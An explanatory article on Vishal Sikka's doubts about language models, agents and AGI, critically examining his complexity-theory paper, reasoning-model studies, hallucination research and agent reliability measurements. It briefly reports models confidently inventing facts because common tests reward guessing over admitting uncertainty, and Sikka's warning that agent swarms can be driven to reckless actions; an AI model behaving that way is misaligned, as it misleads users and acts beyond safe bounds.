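# Vishal Sikka's doubts about large language models, autonomous agents and AGI

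## Who Vishal Sikka is and what he has claimed

Vishal Sikka (born 1967) is an Indian-born American computer scientist and software executive. He was chief technology officer of SAP, the German maker of business software, and then chief executive of Infosys, one of India's largest IT services companies. He has since founded two companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) to large businesses. Yet he publicly doubts large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn from huge amounts of text and produce an answer one small piece at a time. Sikka holds that nobody can rely on an LLM working alone for complex tasks. He thinks that agents, systems in which an LLM takes actions as well as producing text, have the same weakness. He also says talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, is nonsense.

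### Career

Sikka finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1996. According to Oracle's short biography, *Vishal Sikka*, he worked at SAP from 2002 to 2014. He sat on SAP's executive board from 2010 and led the development of HANA, a database that holds its data in main memory so that queries run quickly. In August 2014 he became the first chief executive of Infosys who was not one of its founders, and he resigned three years later. He started Vianai Systems in 2019 with $50 million. Fortune India reported that the company raised another $140 million in June 2021 from investors including SoftBank's Vision Fund 2. His newest company, Hang Ten Systems, builds and runs business software with the help of AI agents. It announced $32 million in funding from the venture firms Mayfield and Aramco Ventures in June 2026. Channel Dive's report on the launch said that Sikka "most recently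 ran" an AI analytics firm, presumably Vianai, so he may no longer be in charge there.

Sikka's connection with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, goes back to its founding in December 2015, when Infosys gave it money. In Business Today's *What did he see?* (2026), he called the money a donation and put the sum at "$3 million or something like that". OpenAI's founding announcement (2015) confirms that it was a donation, listing Infosys among the donors and Sikka among five advisors. The announcement also mentions $1 billion, which is the total that all the funders had committed. The only source for the $3 million is Sikka's memory, which is slightly inexact about dates. He said he made the gift eleven years ago, when he "had just started" at Infosys, but he had been chief executive for sixteen months by then. Business Today's *AI Is Just A Tool, Not A Friend* (2026) calls the money an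 "early investment", which is wrong if the word implies a stake, since OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to sell.

### How a language model produces text, and what an agent adds

An LLM processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Sanjay Rajagopalan, Vianai's chief design and strategy officer, uses the unfinished sentence "the sky is" to explain how an LLM generates text on an undated Intel podcast. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only three candidates: "blue" at 60%, "clear" at 30% and "falling" at 10%. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a vast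 body of existing writing. They then tune it with people's ratings of its answers.

The program doesn't have to pick the most likely token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In the usual formula, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the probability of "blue" rises to 78% and that of "falling" drops to 2%, while at T = 2 "blue" drops to 47% and "falling" rises to 19%. As T approaches zero, the probability of "blue" approaches 100%. Rajagopalan blames this randomness for the times when a model's output goes badly wrong, and suggests that a temperature of zero would stop it making up citations. That would be at most a partial fix, because the most likely continuation of a text can still be false.

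An agent puts such a model in a loop with other software. A shop, for example, might let an agent handle refunds. A program sends the LLM the customer's complaint and a list of permitted actions, and the LLM produces text that names one, such as looking up order 1182. The program looks up the order, adds the result to the text and runs the LLM again. This time the output may be an instruction to refund $40. The program then pays the refund, perhaps before anyone has read the text. A wrong answer in a chat window misinforms somebody, but in the refund loop it becomes a wrong action and stays in the text from which the LLM produces its next step.

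### What he has said since 2019

Sikka expressed doubts about AI before ChatGPT was released. When Vianai launched in September 2019, he told Knowledge at Wharton that AI systems were "incredibly powerful perceptual engines" with "no idea about what is happening in the world". He granted that one system had just passed an eighth-grade test and that several had outscored people on a well-known set of reading questions. Around 2022, in the Fortune India interview, he said that AI amplifies human judgment and cannot replace it, and that the largest language models fell well short of human comprehension when asked a new, non-trivial question. He added that a car able to drive itself anywhere would not exist even in fifty years.

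Sikka's fullest early statement on chatbots comes from an interview with Menon (2023) for the American Bazaar in March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. He called ChatGPT "a wonderful advancement" and said that it predicts the next word again and again, "and suddenly, you have a poem". But he said such systems have "absolutely no idea what they are saying". To show what was missing, he borrowed an invented word, "schwister", for a sister between 12 and 17 years old. A person who hears the definition once can immediately say whether they have a schwister, he said, whereas the common types of AI might need many examples of what is and is not one. This is a fair criticism of older image and pattern classifiers, but it was already out of date for language models, since ChatGPT could apply a new word from a definition in the user's message.

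In the 2023 interview, Sikka warned that decisions based on a model's output could be unfair or incorrect, but the word "hallucination", which usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact, does not appear. It is hard to find much from Sikka himself on hallucination in 2023 and 2024, though material from his company, Vianai, is easier to find. In a press release on Reworked for veryLLM, a free toolkit for checking the accuracy of LLM responses, Vianai said hallucination was the reason many enterprises would not allow LLMs in their most important systems. Rajagopalan, on the podcast, defined hallucination as a model's tendency to be occasionally "confidently incorrect" among many correct statements. Both sources show what Vianai was selling and how its staff explained it, but neither gives Sikka's own words. 8it's *Can enterprise tech redeem itself with generative AI?*, an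 undated repost, announces a two-part interview in which Sikka gives customers questions to help them tell solid vendors from pretenders.

In 2025 he co-wrote a paper that argues from the theory of computation that LLMs have limits. In February 2026 he made several public appearances in India around the India AI Impact Summit. On 18 February, in the session where he recalled the OpenAI donation, he said that generative AI is "inherently hallucinatory" because it works with probabilities and answers a prompt by choosing "the most likely next token". He used this to argue for regulation, saying that people sit comfortably in a room because building rules keep the roof up, and that even barbers work under regulation.

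He went further in an NDTV interview, *Best Way To Predict Future Is To Invent It*, which seems to date from the same week. He said that an LLM asked who Barack Obama's father was does not know who Obama is or what a father is; it produces the next most likely word, and "in that sense, every response from an LLM is a hallucination". He also warned that giving agents control of computer or messaging systems "at hyper speed and scale" could end in catastrophe. In his summit speech on 19 February, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Vishal Sikka* (2026), he named hallucinations as one of the main things keeping AI out of enterprises. He added that "swarms of agents" can be made to do "completely reckless things", and that nobody yet has a way to understand or deal with this.

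On 20 September 2026, in his most recent statement of this kind, Sikka rejected warnings that AI will wipe people out (Business Today, *AI ending humanity is nonsense*, 2026). He noted that the warnings come from people inside the leading AI laboratories and said, "Who knows what the reasoning for that is."

### Three claims that need separate tests

Sikka's claim about LLMs concerns complex tasks and a model that works alone, with no other component to check its output. In interviews he supports it by describing how LLMs produce text. The description is roughly right, but it doesn't prove the claim, because a program that picks tokens by probability may still pick the right ones nearly every time. Whether it does has to be measured. Calling every response a hallucination confuses the issue further, because the word then covers both the answer that correctly names Barack Obama Sr. and the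 answer that names somebody else. A bank deciding whether to use an LLM needs to know how often it will get wrong answers, so Rajagopalan's narrower usage is more helpful. The 2025 paper argues instead from the amount of computation a model can perform, and it stretches "hallucination" to mean any failure to carry out the task asked. Unlike the argument from the interviews, this one could establish a limit if its steps hold.

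Sikka's argument applies to agents only if nothing else in the loop catches the model's mistakes. That is sometimes true, as in the refund example, but an agent that writes code can also run it, read the error message and try again, so it may fail less often than the LLM does on a single attempt. His February warnings about recklessness are a separate worry, because an agent that carries out every instruction perfectly is still dangerous if somebody gives it bad instructions and too much access.

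The claim about AGI does not follow from either of these. Someone could accept that a bare LLM is unreliable and still expect AGI from LLMs joined to other components, or from a design that does not exist yet. The claim also differs from his September dismissal of extinction talk, since a person can expect AGI soon and think it harmless. Sikka's free use of the word "nonsense" makes his claims easier to confuse. In the NDTV interview he applied it to the idea that only a chosen few may dictate how AI works. In his February keynote he called AI safety "an existential issue", which seems at odds with his September remark, though perhaps he meant only that the issue is vital. He compared AI to nuclear power, a dangerous technology that, in his view, people have run safely for more than eighty years.

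### What he does not claim

Despite his doubts, Sikka opened his keynote by saying that people who know what they are doing with AI are "astonishingly effective" with it. He gave the example of a friend from his Stanford days who runs a large public online service. Fifteen engineers had built the service over nine months, and the friend rebuilt it alone in 14 days with an AI coding tool. Sikka counted this as a productivity gain of more than 250 times. That is correct for labour, which fell from about 4,100 person-days to 14, but the gain in elapsed time was only about twentyfold, and the friend had a finished service to copy. Sikka added that his friend is a genius and that few people will see such a gain.

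His other example in the speech was a distributor of home goods that ran simulations of its options and decided within a few days to leave a country. The distributor told him that this would once have taken a year and a team of consultants. The software was Vianai's, so the story is partly an advertisement, but it fits his next point, that people have to understand AI's limitations and know how to overcome them to use it effectively. He sees a good deal of money in closing the gap between LLMs and the business users who need correct answers.

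He also acknowledges AI's effect on jobs. A few days before the summit, during a fall in Indian software shares, Business Today reported him as saying that the disruption to software development and repetitive knowledge work "is real" and that the change is "incredibly fast", though it takes time to spread across industries. By the time he launched Hang Ten in June, he was calling AI a transformational force, according to Business Today's *It is time to ride this wave* (2026). The new company's pitch depends on this. In a blog post that Channel Dive quoted, Sikka wrote that AI code generation had "materially cut the marginal cost and timeframe" of building advanced business software, and he listed "agentic code generation" among the things Hang Ten would sell.

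## The argument that a language model has a fixed computing budget

Sikka makes his mathematical case against LLMs in *Hallucination Stations*, a six-page paper that he wrote with Varin Sikka of Stanford University and posted online in July 2025. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue from computational complexity, the study of how the number of steps a task needs grows with the size of its input. They reason that an LLM does a fixed amount of arithmetic on a prompt of a given length. Some prompts contain tasks that need more arithmetic than that, so they conclude that the LLM must get those tasks wrong.

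It is unclear whether the paper passed peer review. In January 2026 the latest version was still the one Sikka and Sikka had posted on 15 July 2025, with a note that they would submit it to AAAI-26, a large AI conference. An unofficial page of paper summaries, *Hallucination Detection*, lists it under that conference, which is weak evidence that the conference accepted it.

### The premises and the theorem

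A transformer, the neural network design behind most LLMs, turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and compares every token with the others. A prompt of N tokens has about N² pairs, and each comparison takes about d multiplications, which gives N²·d operations. The Sikkas treat this as the total for the whole model and write it as O(N²·d), a notation that describes how the number of operations grows and ignores constant factors. The prompt's content doesn't affect this number, so a request to explain renewable energy and an algebra puzzle take the same number of operations if both are 17 tokens long.

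The Sikkas then describe tasks that need more computation, such as listing every possible string of k tokens from a set of n tokens, or multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers). In Theorem 1, they claim that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is the size of the problem and is smaller than N, an LLM or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They apply the same limit to agents that check other agents' work.

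The proof is one paragraph long and uses the time-hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. They proved that a computer with sufficiently more time can solve some yes-or-no problems that it cannot solve with less. The Sikkas conclude that an LLM cannot do any task that needs more than N²·d steps, including their own examples.

The Sikkas are right that the work is fixed for a single forward pass, which is one run of the network and produces one new token. But an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes, so the total work grows with the length of the answer. The Sikkas describe this token-by-token process themselves, yet their theorem compares the work needed for the whole task with the work done in one pass.

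### The operation count

The Sikkas ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small LLM from Meta, on 17 tokens and counted 109,243,372,873 operations. This model's vectors have 3,072 numbers, so their formula, N²·d, gives 17 × 17 × 3,072, or 887,808. The measured figure is about 123,000 times larger.

The difference comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-3.2-3B has about 3.21 billion of them, and for each token, a forward pass uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Two operations times 3.21 billion parameters times 17 tokens is 109 billion operations, which matches the measurement. The Sikkas mention that attention, the step that compares tokens, adds a further N·d² term to the computation. They drop this term, saying that N is usually much larger than d, although in their own example N is 17 and d is 3,072.

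This mistake doesn't invalidate the argument, because the count is still fixed for a given prompt length. But it means the paper understates the budget, and a larger budget allows more tasks.

### Whether the tasks really exceed the budget

Theorem 1 fails even with the smaller budget. If a task needs n³ steps and n = 100, it needs a million steps, while a prompt of 1,000 tokens allows N²·d, or about three billion. The theorem requires only that n be smaller than N, which doesn't guarantee that n³ is larger than N²·d. The notation is also a problem, because O(n³) is an upper limit on the number of steps and so includes easy tasks as well as hard ones.

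The matrix example has the same problem. Multiplying two n×n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. A prompt containing both matrices in full has at least 2n² tokens, so the budget of N²·d operations is at least 4n⁴·d, which is larger than n³ for every n. For two 100×100 matrices, the budget is over a trillion operations and the task needs about a million. The Sikkas also say that an LLM will fail once the dimensions exceed the size of its vocabulary, the number of different tokens it can use. But vocabulary size doesn't limit the number of operations in this way, and matrices that large would not fit in any existing model's prompt.

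Listing every string of k tokens does take a lot of computation. With n possible tokens there are n^k strings, so two tokens and a length of 40 give about a trillion. Any computer would need a trillion steps to print the list, and an LLM would run at least one forward pass for each token it printed. The difficulty is the length of the output, since each string follows from the last by a simple rule, like the readings on an odometer. The Sikkas also say that an LLM cannot answer the variant question of "how many" strings there are. That is wrong, because the formula n^k gives the answer without listing the strings. Ten tokens and a length of six, for example, give a million.

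The counting example shows a more general gap in the argument. Proving that a task takes too much computation requires showing that every possible method does, and the Sikkas mostly give the number of steps for one known method. They cite the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network in a number of steps that grows as the cube of the number of points. Many computer scientists assumed that no method could do substantially better. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. The improvement is tiny, but it shows that the task doesn't require a cubic number of steps. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

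The time-hierarchy theorem can't fill this gap. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that some problems need more time than a given limit allows, but they constructed those problems specially for the proof. The theorem doesn't establish whether matrix multiplication or shortest paths are among them. The Sikkas do have one example that works by definition, since an LLM can't follow a prompt telling it to carry out more floating-point operations than it performs in responding. But few users ask for a quantity of arithmetic instead of an answer.

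### What a single forward pass cannot do

A better reason to think that one forward pass is limited concerns the order of the work more than its amount. A transformer has a fixed number of layers that run one after another, though many operations within each layer run at once. This design suits a task made of many independent pieces, but it may not suit a long chain of steps that depend on each other, even if the chain needs very little arithmetic.

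Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit of this kind for a single layer. Their example is a prompt that names Frédéric Chopin's father, gives that man's birthday, and then asks for the birthday of Chopin's father. The model has to look up one fact and use the result to look up another. The task can be divided among three people. Xavier has the question, Grace has a list of fathers, and Faye has a list of n people's birthdays. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace tells him who the father is. Faye doesn't know which person matters, so her message has to cover her whole list, which takes about n·log₂n bits if there are n possible birthdays.

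A single attention layer is limited in the same way. It can pass only H·(d+1)·p bits from the part of the prompt with the birthdays to the place where the answer appears. H is the number of attention heads (units that compare tokens in parallel), d is the length of the vector each head produces, and p is the number of bits per number. If this total is less than n·log₂n, where n is the number of people, the layer must get some questions wrong. A layer of Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads with vectors of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, it can pass on about 49,500 bits, so the limit applies from roughly 4,100 people. With 8,192 people and random lists, the layer would be wrong at least 17% of the time.

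Real LLMs have dozens of layers, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for more than one. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) later extended the approach to any fixed number of layers, using longer chains of lookups. In Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, Peng explains that a larger model can solve harder problems, but that problems can grow too.

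*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), states the general result in terms of circuits. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers in a single forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, if the number of components grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Most researchers believe that many everyday computations lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it, so the strongest claims about what a forward pass cannot do depend on conjectures.

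Neither kind of limit explains every failure. In early 2023 Nouha Dziri's team at the Allen Institute for AI asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to multiply numbers. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-4 was right 59% of the time with three-digit numbers and 4% with four-digit ones. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 small multiplications and some addition, so GPT-4 had enough operations available. Multiplication also lies within TC⁰, so a suitable transformer could have done it. More likely, GPT-4 failed because training had not produced such a transformer.

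### Whether reasoning models escape the limit

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The Sikkas ask whether these extra tokens help and answer that "intuitively we don't believe they do", leaving a more rigorous analysis for later. They reason that each pass through the model still does the same limited amount of computation, and that models write far fewer reasoning tokens than many complex tasks would need.

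The argument from how little a model computes in each pass is mistaken. An ordinary processor also does very little in each cycle, but it can run long programs because it stores intermediate results and continues from them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can also extend its computation by writing out intermediate steps. The Sikkas do not cite this work, which appeared almost two years before theirs.

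Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard simplified model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each new token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To produce the next token, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then retrieves the symbol the machine wrote when it was last there. A computation of t steps therefore takes t tokens.

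How much this helps depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input:

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Growing as the logarithm of the input length | Little more than with none |
| Growing in proportion to the input length | Tasks such as tracking a machine through a long series of states |
| Growing as any fixed power of the input length | Exactly the problems in P |

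P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. It includes yes-or-no versions of the matrix and shortest-path problems that the Sikkas use as examples. So a transformer that writes out enough steps can in principle solve problems that Theorem 1 rules out.

Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered design, though Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual form of attention can also imitate any Turing machine if they may write without limit. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large transformer so many times is probably impractical, so the Sikkas' point about the number of tokens has some force. At one token per step, a task of a million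 steps would take a million tokens, which is slow and expensive, but this practical limit eases as computing gets cheaper.

### Apple's puzzle study

The Sikkas cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that reasoning models fail on complex problems. The researchers tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The researchers ran reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 25 times at each puzzle size, allowed them up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator.

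The ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better on easy puzzles, while the reasoning versions did better on harder ones. As the puzzles got harder still, the accuracy of both collapsed. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves respectively. Near that point the reasoning models also wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference.

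In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the LLM Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the tests did not distinguish an inability to solve a puzzle from a limit on output. Some models had stopped early and written that they were keeping the answer short. Lawsen also pointed out that the larger versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though there were few trials.

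The River Crossing objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version. The objection about output length is weaker. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a list of moves for eight disks would take about 2,600 tokens, far below the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, long before the models could have run out of space. The models succeeded at the program test, but that is a different task, since the Tower of Hanoi program is in many textbooks and a model can reproduce it without tracking any disks.

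Still, the collapse is poor evidence for a computing budget. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, and the Sikkas counted 109 billion operations for only 17 tokens. A small, steady error rate explains much of the pattern better. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will solve the puzzle with five disks in 73% of attempts, with eight disks in 8%, and with ten disks almost never. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers newer models including GPT-5 Pro, also describes a sharp collapse as disks are added and says that errors compound. Compounding errors don't explain the drop in reasoning tokens, however.

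Catching errors helps LLMs complete long tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), researchers used an LLM to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked the LLM for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The result is evidence against a computing limit on the task, but it supports Sikka's more modest claim that a single LLM working alone is unreliable over long tasks. The Sikkas also accept that several LLMs together can do more than one alone.

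### Failing to compute and stating a falsehood

Theorem 1 uses "hallucinate" in the paper's wide sense, which includes even a correct answer that the LLM reached by accident. The argument therefore has little bearing on the made-up facts that worry most users. Giving a stranger's date of birth takes almost no computation, and a model that has never seen the date can't work it out with any amount of arithmetic. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli make a similar distinction in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), which the Sikkas cite, where they acknowledge that their own proof, also based on the theory of computation, does not cover hallucinations on problems that a model can compute.

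Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, give a more convincing explanation of why models state false facts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked an LLM for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

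Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Their analysis doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting the next token. That also weakens Sikka's argument, made in interviews, that models hallucinate because they choose the most likely next token.

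Recent measurements suggest that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures how often they guess when they can't give the right answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort setting. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

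These figures are the share of false answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not overall error rates. If two models each failed to answer 40 questions out of 100 correctly, the one with a 59% rate would have given about 24 false answers and declined the other 16 questions, while the one with a 4% rate would have given only one or two false answers. A model can lower its rate by declining more often, so a low rate doesn't show that it knows more. But essentially all LLMs in use today are built on transformers, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, so a limit common to every transformer is unlikely to explain why one model's rate is nearly fifteen times another's.

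## Why he distrusts autonomous agents and what he would build instead

Sikka's case against agents starts from the same computing limit as his case against LLMs. Sikka and Sikka point out that any task for an LLM can also become a task for an agent, so they conclude that an agent built on an LLM can't do what the LLM can't compute. They worry more about agents because companies now offer agents that make payments, book travel, file taxes and manage industrial equipment.

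Even if Theorem 1 were sound, the limit would matter less for agents, because agents can use tools. An agent that needs to multiply two large matrices can write a short program and run it on an ordinary processor. The more serious problem is that small error rates compound over a long task, as in the Tower of Hanoi, unless something catches the mistakes. The Sikkas argue that a second LLM agent can't catch them in general.

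### Can one agent check another?

The Sikkas imagine one agent solving a problem that takes at least n³ steps and a second agent checking the solution. The second agent also runs on an LLM, so it has the same limit on computation. They assume that checking takes at least as many steps as solving, and conclude that the second agent "cannot accurately verify" the first one's work. They say checking is often harder than the task itself.

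Matrix multiplication, one of their own examples, is much easier to check than to do. Suppose an agent multiplies matrices A and B and reports the answer C. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test, which multiplies B by a random list x of zeros and ones, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times x. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 rounds with fresh lists would miss the error less than once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, while finding C by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

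The Sikkas' main example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 20 cities there are 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6×10¹⁶. The Sikkas say that checking whether a route is the shortest would mean comparing it with all the others, which would take nearly two years at a billion routes a second. But they get this figure by ruling out any method faster than brute force.

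Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster exact method in 1962. The best way to finish a trip depends only on where the salesperson is and which cities are left, so for each set of visited cities and each current city, the method keeps only the shortest path found so far. This takes about n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities, or 4×10⁸ for 20 cities. A laptop can do that in seconds, and it is less than 1% of the operations that the Sikkas counted when Llama-3.2-3B read 17 tokens. The small model probably couldn't carry out the method unaided, since it may never have learned to, but an agent with access to a computer could run the method and compare the lengths of the two routes.

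The Sikkas are right that the work eventually becomes unmanageable. Each extra city slightly more than doubles the number of steps, so 60 cities would take about 4×10²¹. Specialised programs solve many larger problems exactly, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Any checker faces this difficulty, including a human expert with a supercomputer, so it is not specific to LLMs.

### Which answers are easy to check

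A dispatcher with the same 20 cities might only need a route shorter than 2,000 kilometres. Checking a route's length takes 20 additions, whereas confirming that it is the shortest means ruling out every other route. Similarly, a simple program can confirm that a staff rota gives everyone a day off and leaves no shift empty, but proving that no cheaper rota exists may take far longer. Many businesses would accept a good rota without that proof.

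Software is harder to check. A test can quickly show that a program gives the right result in one case, but there may be too many cases to test them all. A system with 40 on/off switches has more than a trillion possible states. The Sikkas think this matters especially because so many people use LLMs to write and check software. They have a good point, since a program can pass every available test and still be wrong.

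Some work has no agreed test. A developer whom Willison (2026) quoted on his programming blog in April reported that AI did well at writing code, which either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. It struggled with design, even when the developer understood the problem deeply, because design has no objectively checkable answer. A customer-service agent deciding whether a complaint deserves a refund has the same difficulty.

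An LLM may be a useful checker even if it is imperfect. If an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong and a second agent catches nine mistakes out of ten, only 1% of the tasks end in an undetected error. But models trained on similar text may share blind spots, and if the second agent catches only half the mistakes, the figure is 5%. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, a summary of an interview with a Google DeepMind research leader, describes models as often better at evaluating ideas than at generating them. DeepMind's AI co-scientist, in which models criticise, refine and rank each other's work, reportedly improved dramatically over days of computation. This is a developer's account of its own system, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from the Sikkas' argument.

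### Composite systems and Hila

The Sikkas accept that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities". They don't explain how this fits with their argument about checking. Perhaps they mean that several models can divide up a task but still can't guarantee the result.

For tasks that need accuracy, they point to composite systems, in which an LLM works with other components that constrain or check it. One example is AlphaGeometry2, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry. Its language model suggests adding a point or a line to a diagram, and a separate program derives the consequences using fixed rules. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof. They also cite a paper about Cyc, a huge hand-built collection of facts and rules, and the website of Vianai, Sikka's own company.

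Vianai's version is Hila, which began as a chat assistant for investors in April 2023. In his keynote, Sikka described his company's work as "a layer that sits above the language models" and ensures correctness, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He calls Hila's added component a "knowledge model". Hila's home page describes a system that turns a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. If a manager asks what the company spent on travel in March, an LLM writes the query and the database adds up the figures. The LLM doesn't have to generate the total token by token, which removes one common source of made-up numbers.

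The query itself can still be wrong. It might leave out refunds, or select invoices by payment date when the manager meant travel date. The database would then give an exact answer to a different question. Vianai's remedy is partly to use more LLMs. Its home page describes "a consortium of models" that reviews answers for errors. That may well help, but the Sikkas say this kind of checking will in general not work.

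Sikka also compares his approach to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The comparison is loose, because AlphaFold isn't a chatbot with a checker attached. AlphaFold's co-creator John Jumper explains in Web Directions' *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* that its design includes a component called Evoformer and repeated refinement of the prediction. Evoformer is a neural network that helps produce the prediction, so it is not an independent check on it. Sequoia Capital attributes AlphaFold's success partly to calibrated uncertainty, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers can therefore tell which predictions to double-check in the laboratory. AlphaGeometry2 is a closer match for what Sikka recommends.

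His claim that Hila "does not make mistakes" is much stronger than the company's early claims. When Hila launched, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that its technology "aims to eliminate" hallucination, and Sikka told KMWorld that it gave "precise answers that users can verify". The company now claims on its home page that Hila "Reduced 100% of hallucinations" in benchmark testing, and that accuracy improved by up to 96.42% before "additional services took it to 100%". It doesn't name the benchmark there, describe the questions or say how many there were, and there seems to be no published evaluation behind the claim.

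If Hila answered 100 questions without an error, its true error rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that Hila makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 answers, Vianai would need to test it on about 30,000 suitable questions and find no errors. Even that result would not rule out rare mistakes. The facts used for checking can also be wrong. Domyn (2026), a company that builds AI for finance, notes that knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked entries to keep an LLM accurate, often contain incomplete or contradictory entries. It has built a test of how well hallucination detectors cope with such errors.

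### ServiceNow's reply

ServiceNow, which sells software for handling office requests, has objected that the Sikkas' conclusions don't apply to its agents. Its president, Amit Zavery, said its agents rely less on an LLM than those in the paper, according to Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, a summary of an article in The Register. The company says its agents draw on 20 years of experience and 80 billion workflow instances, and that the LLM is a small part of the product.

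This is a reasonable answer to the paper, whose theorem covers every agent built on an LLM, but it hardly contradicts Sikka's general view, because ServiceNow is describing a composite system. Fortune (2026) reports that ServiceNow's agents have defined roles, work within established procedures and leave a full audit trail.

ServiceNow's published results provide little evidence of accuracy, though. The company told Fortune that one agent resolves IT service-desk cases 99% faster than people do, and the city of Raleigh reported a 98% "deflection rate" on employees' requests. Deflection usually means that a request never reached a human member of staff, so the rate may include employees who gave up as well as those who got the right answer.

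### How reliable agents are in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measurements of the length of tasks that agents can finish. It pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and times them, then runs each agent six times on every task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR uses the results to estimate an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent would have a 50% chance of completing.

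GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14 and a half hours, though it corrected an error in its calculations the following month. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer and probably do better. Agents can do long and complicated work, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger versions of Sikka's claim.

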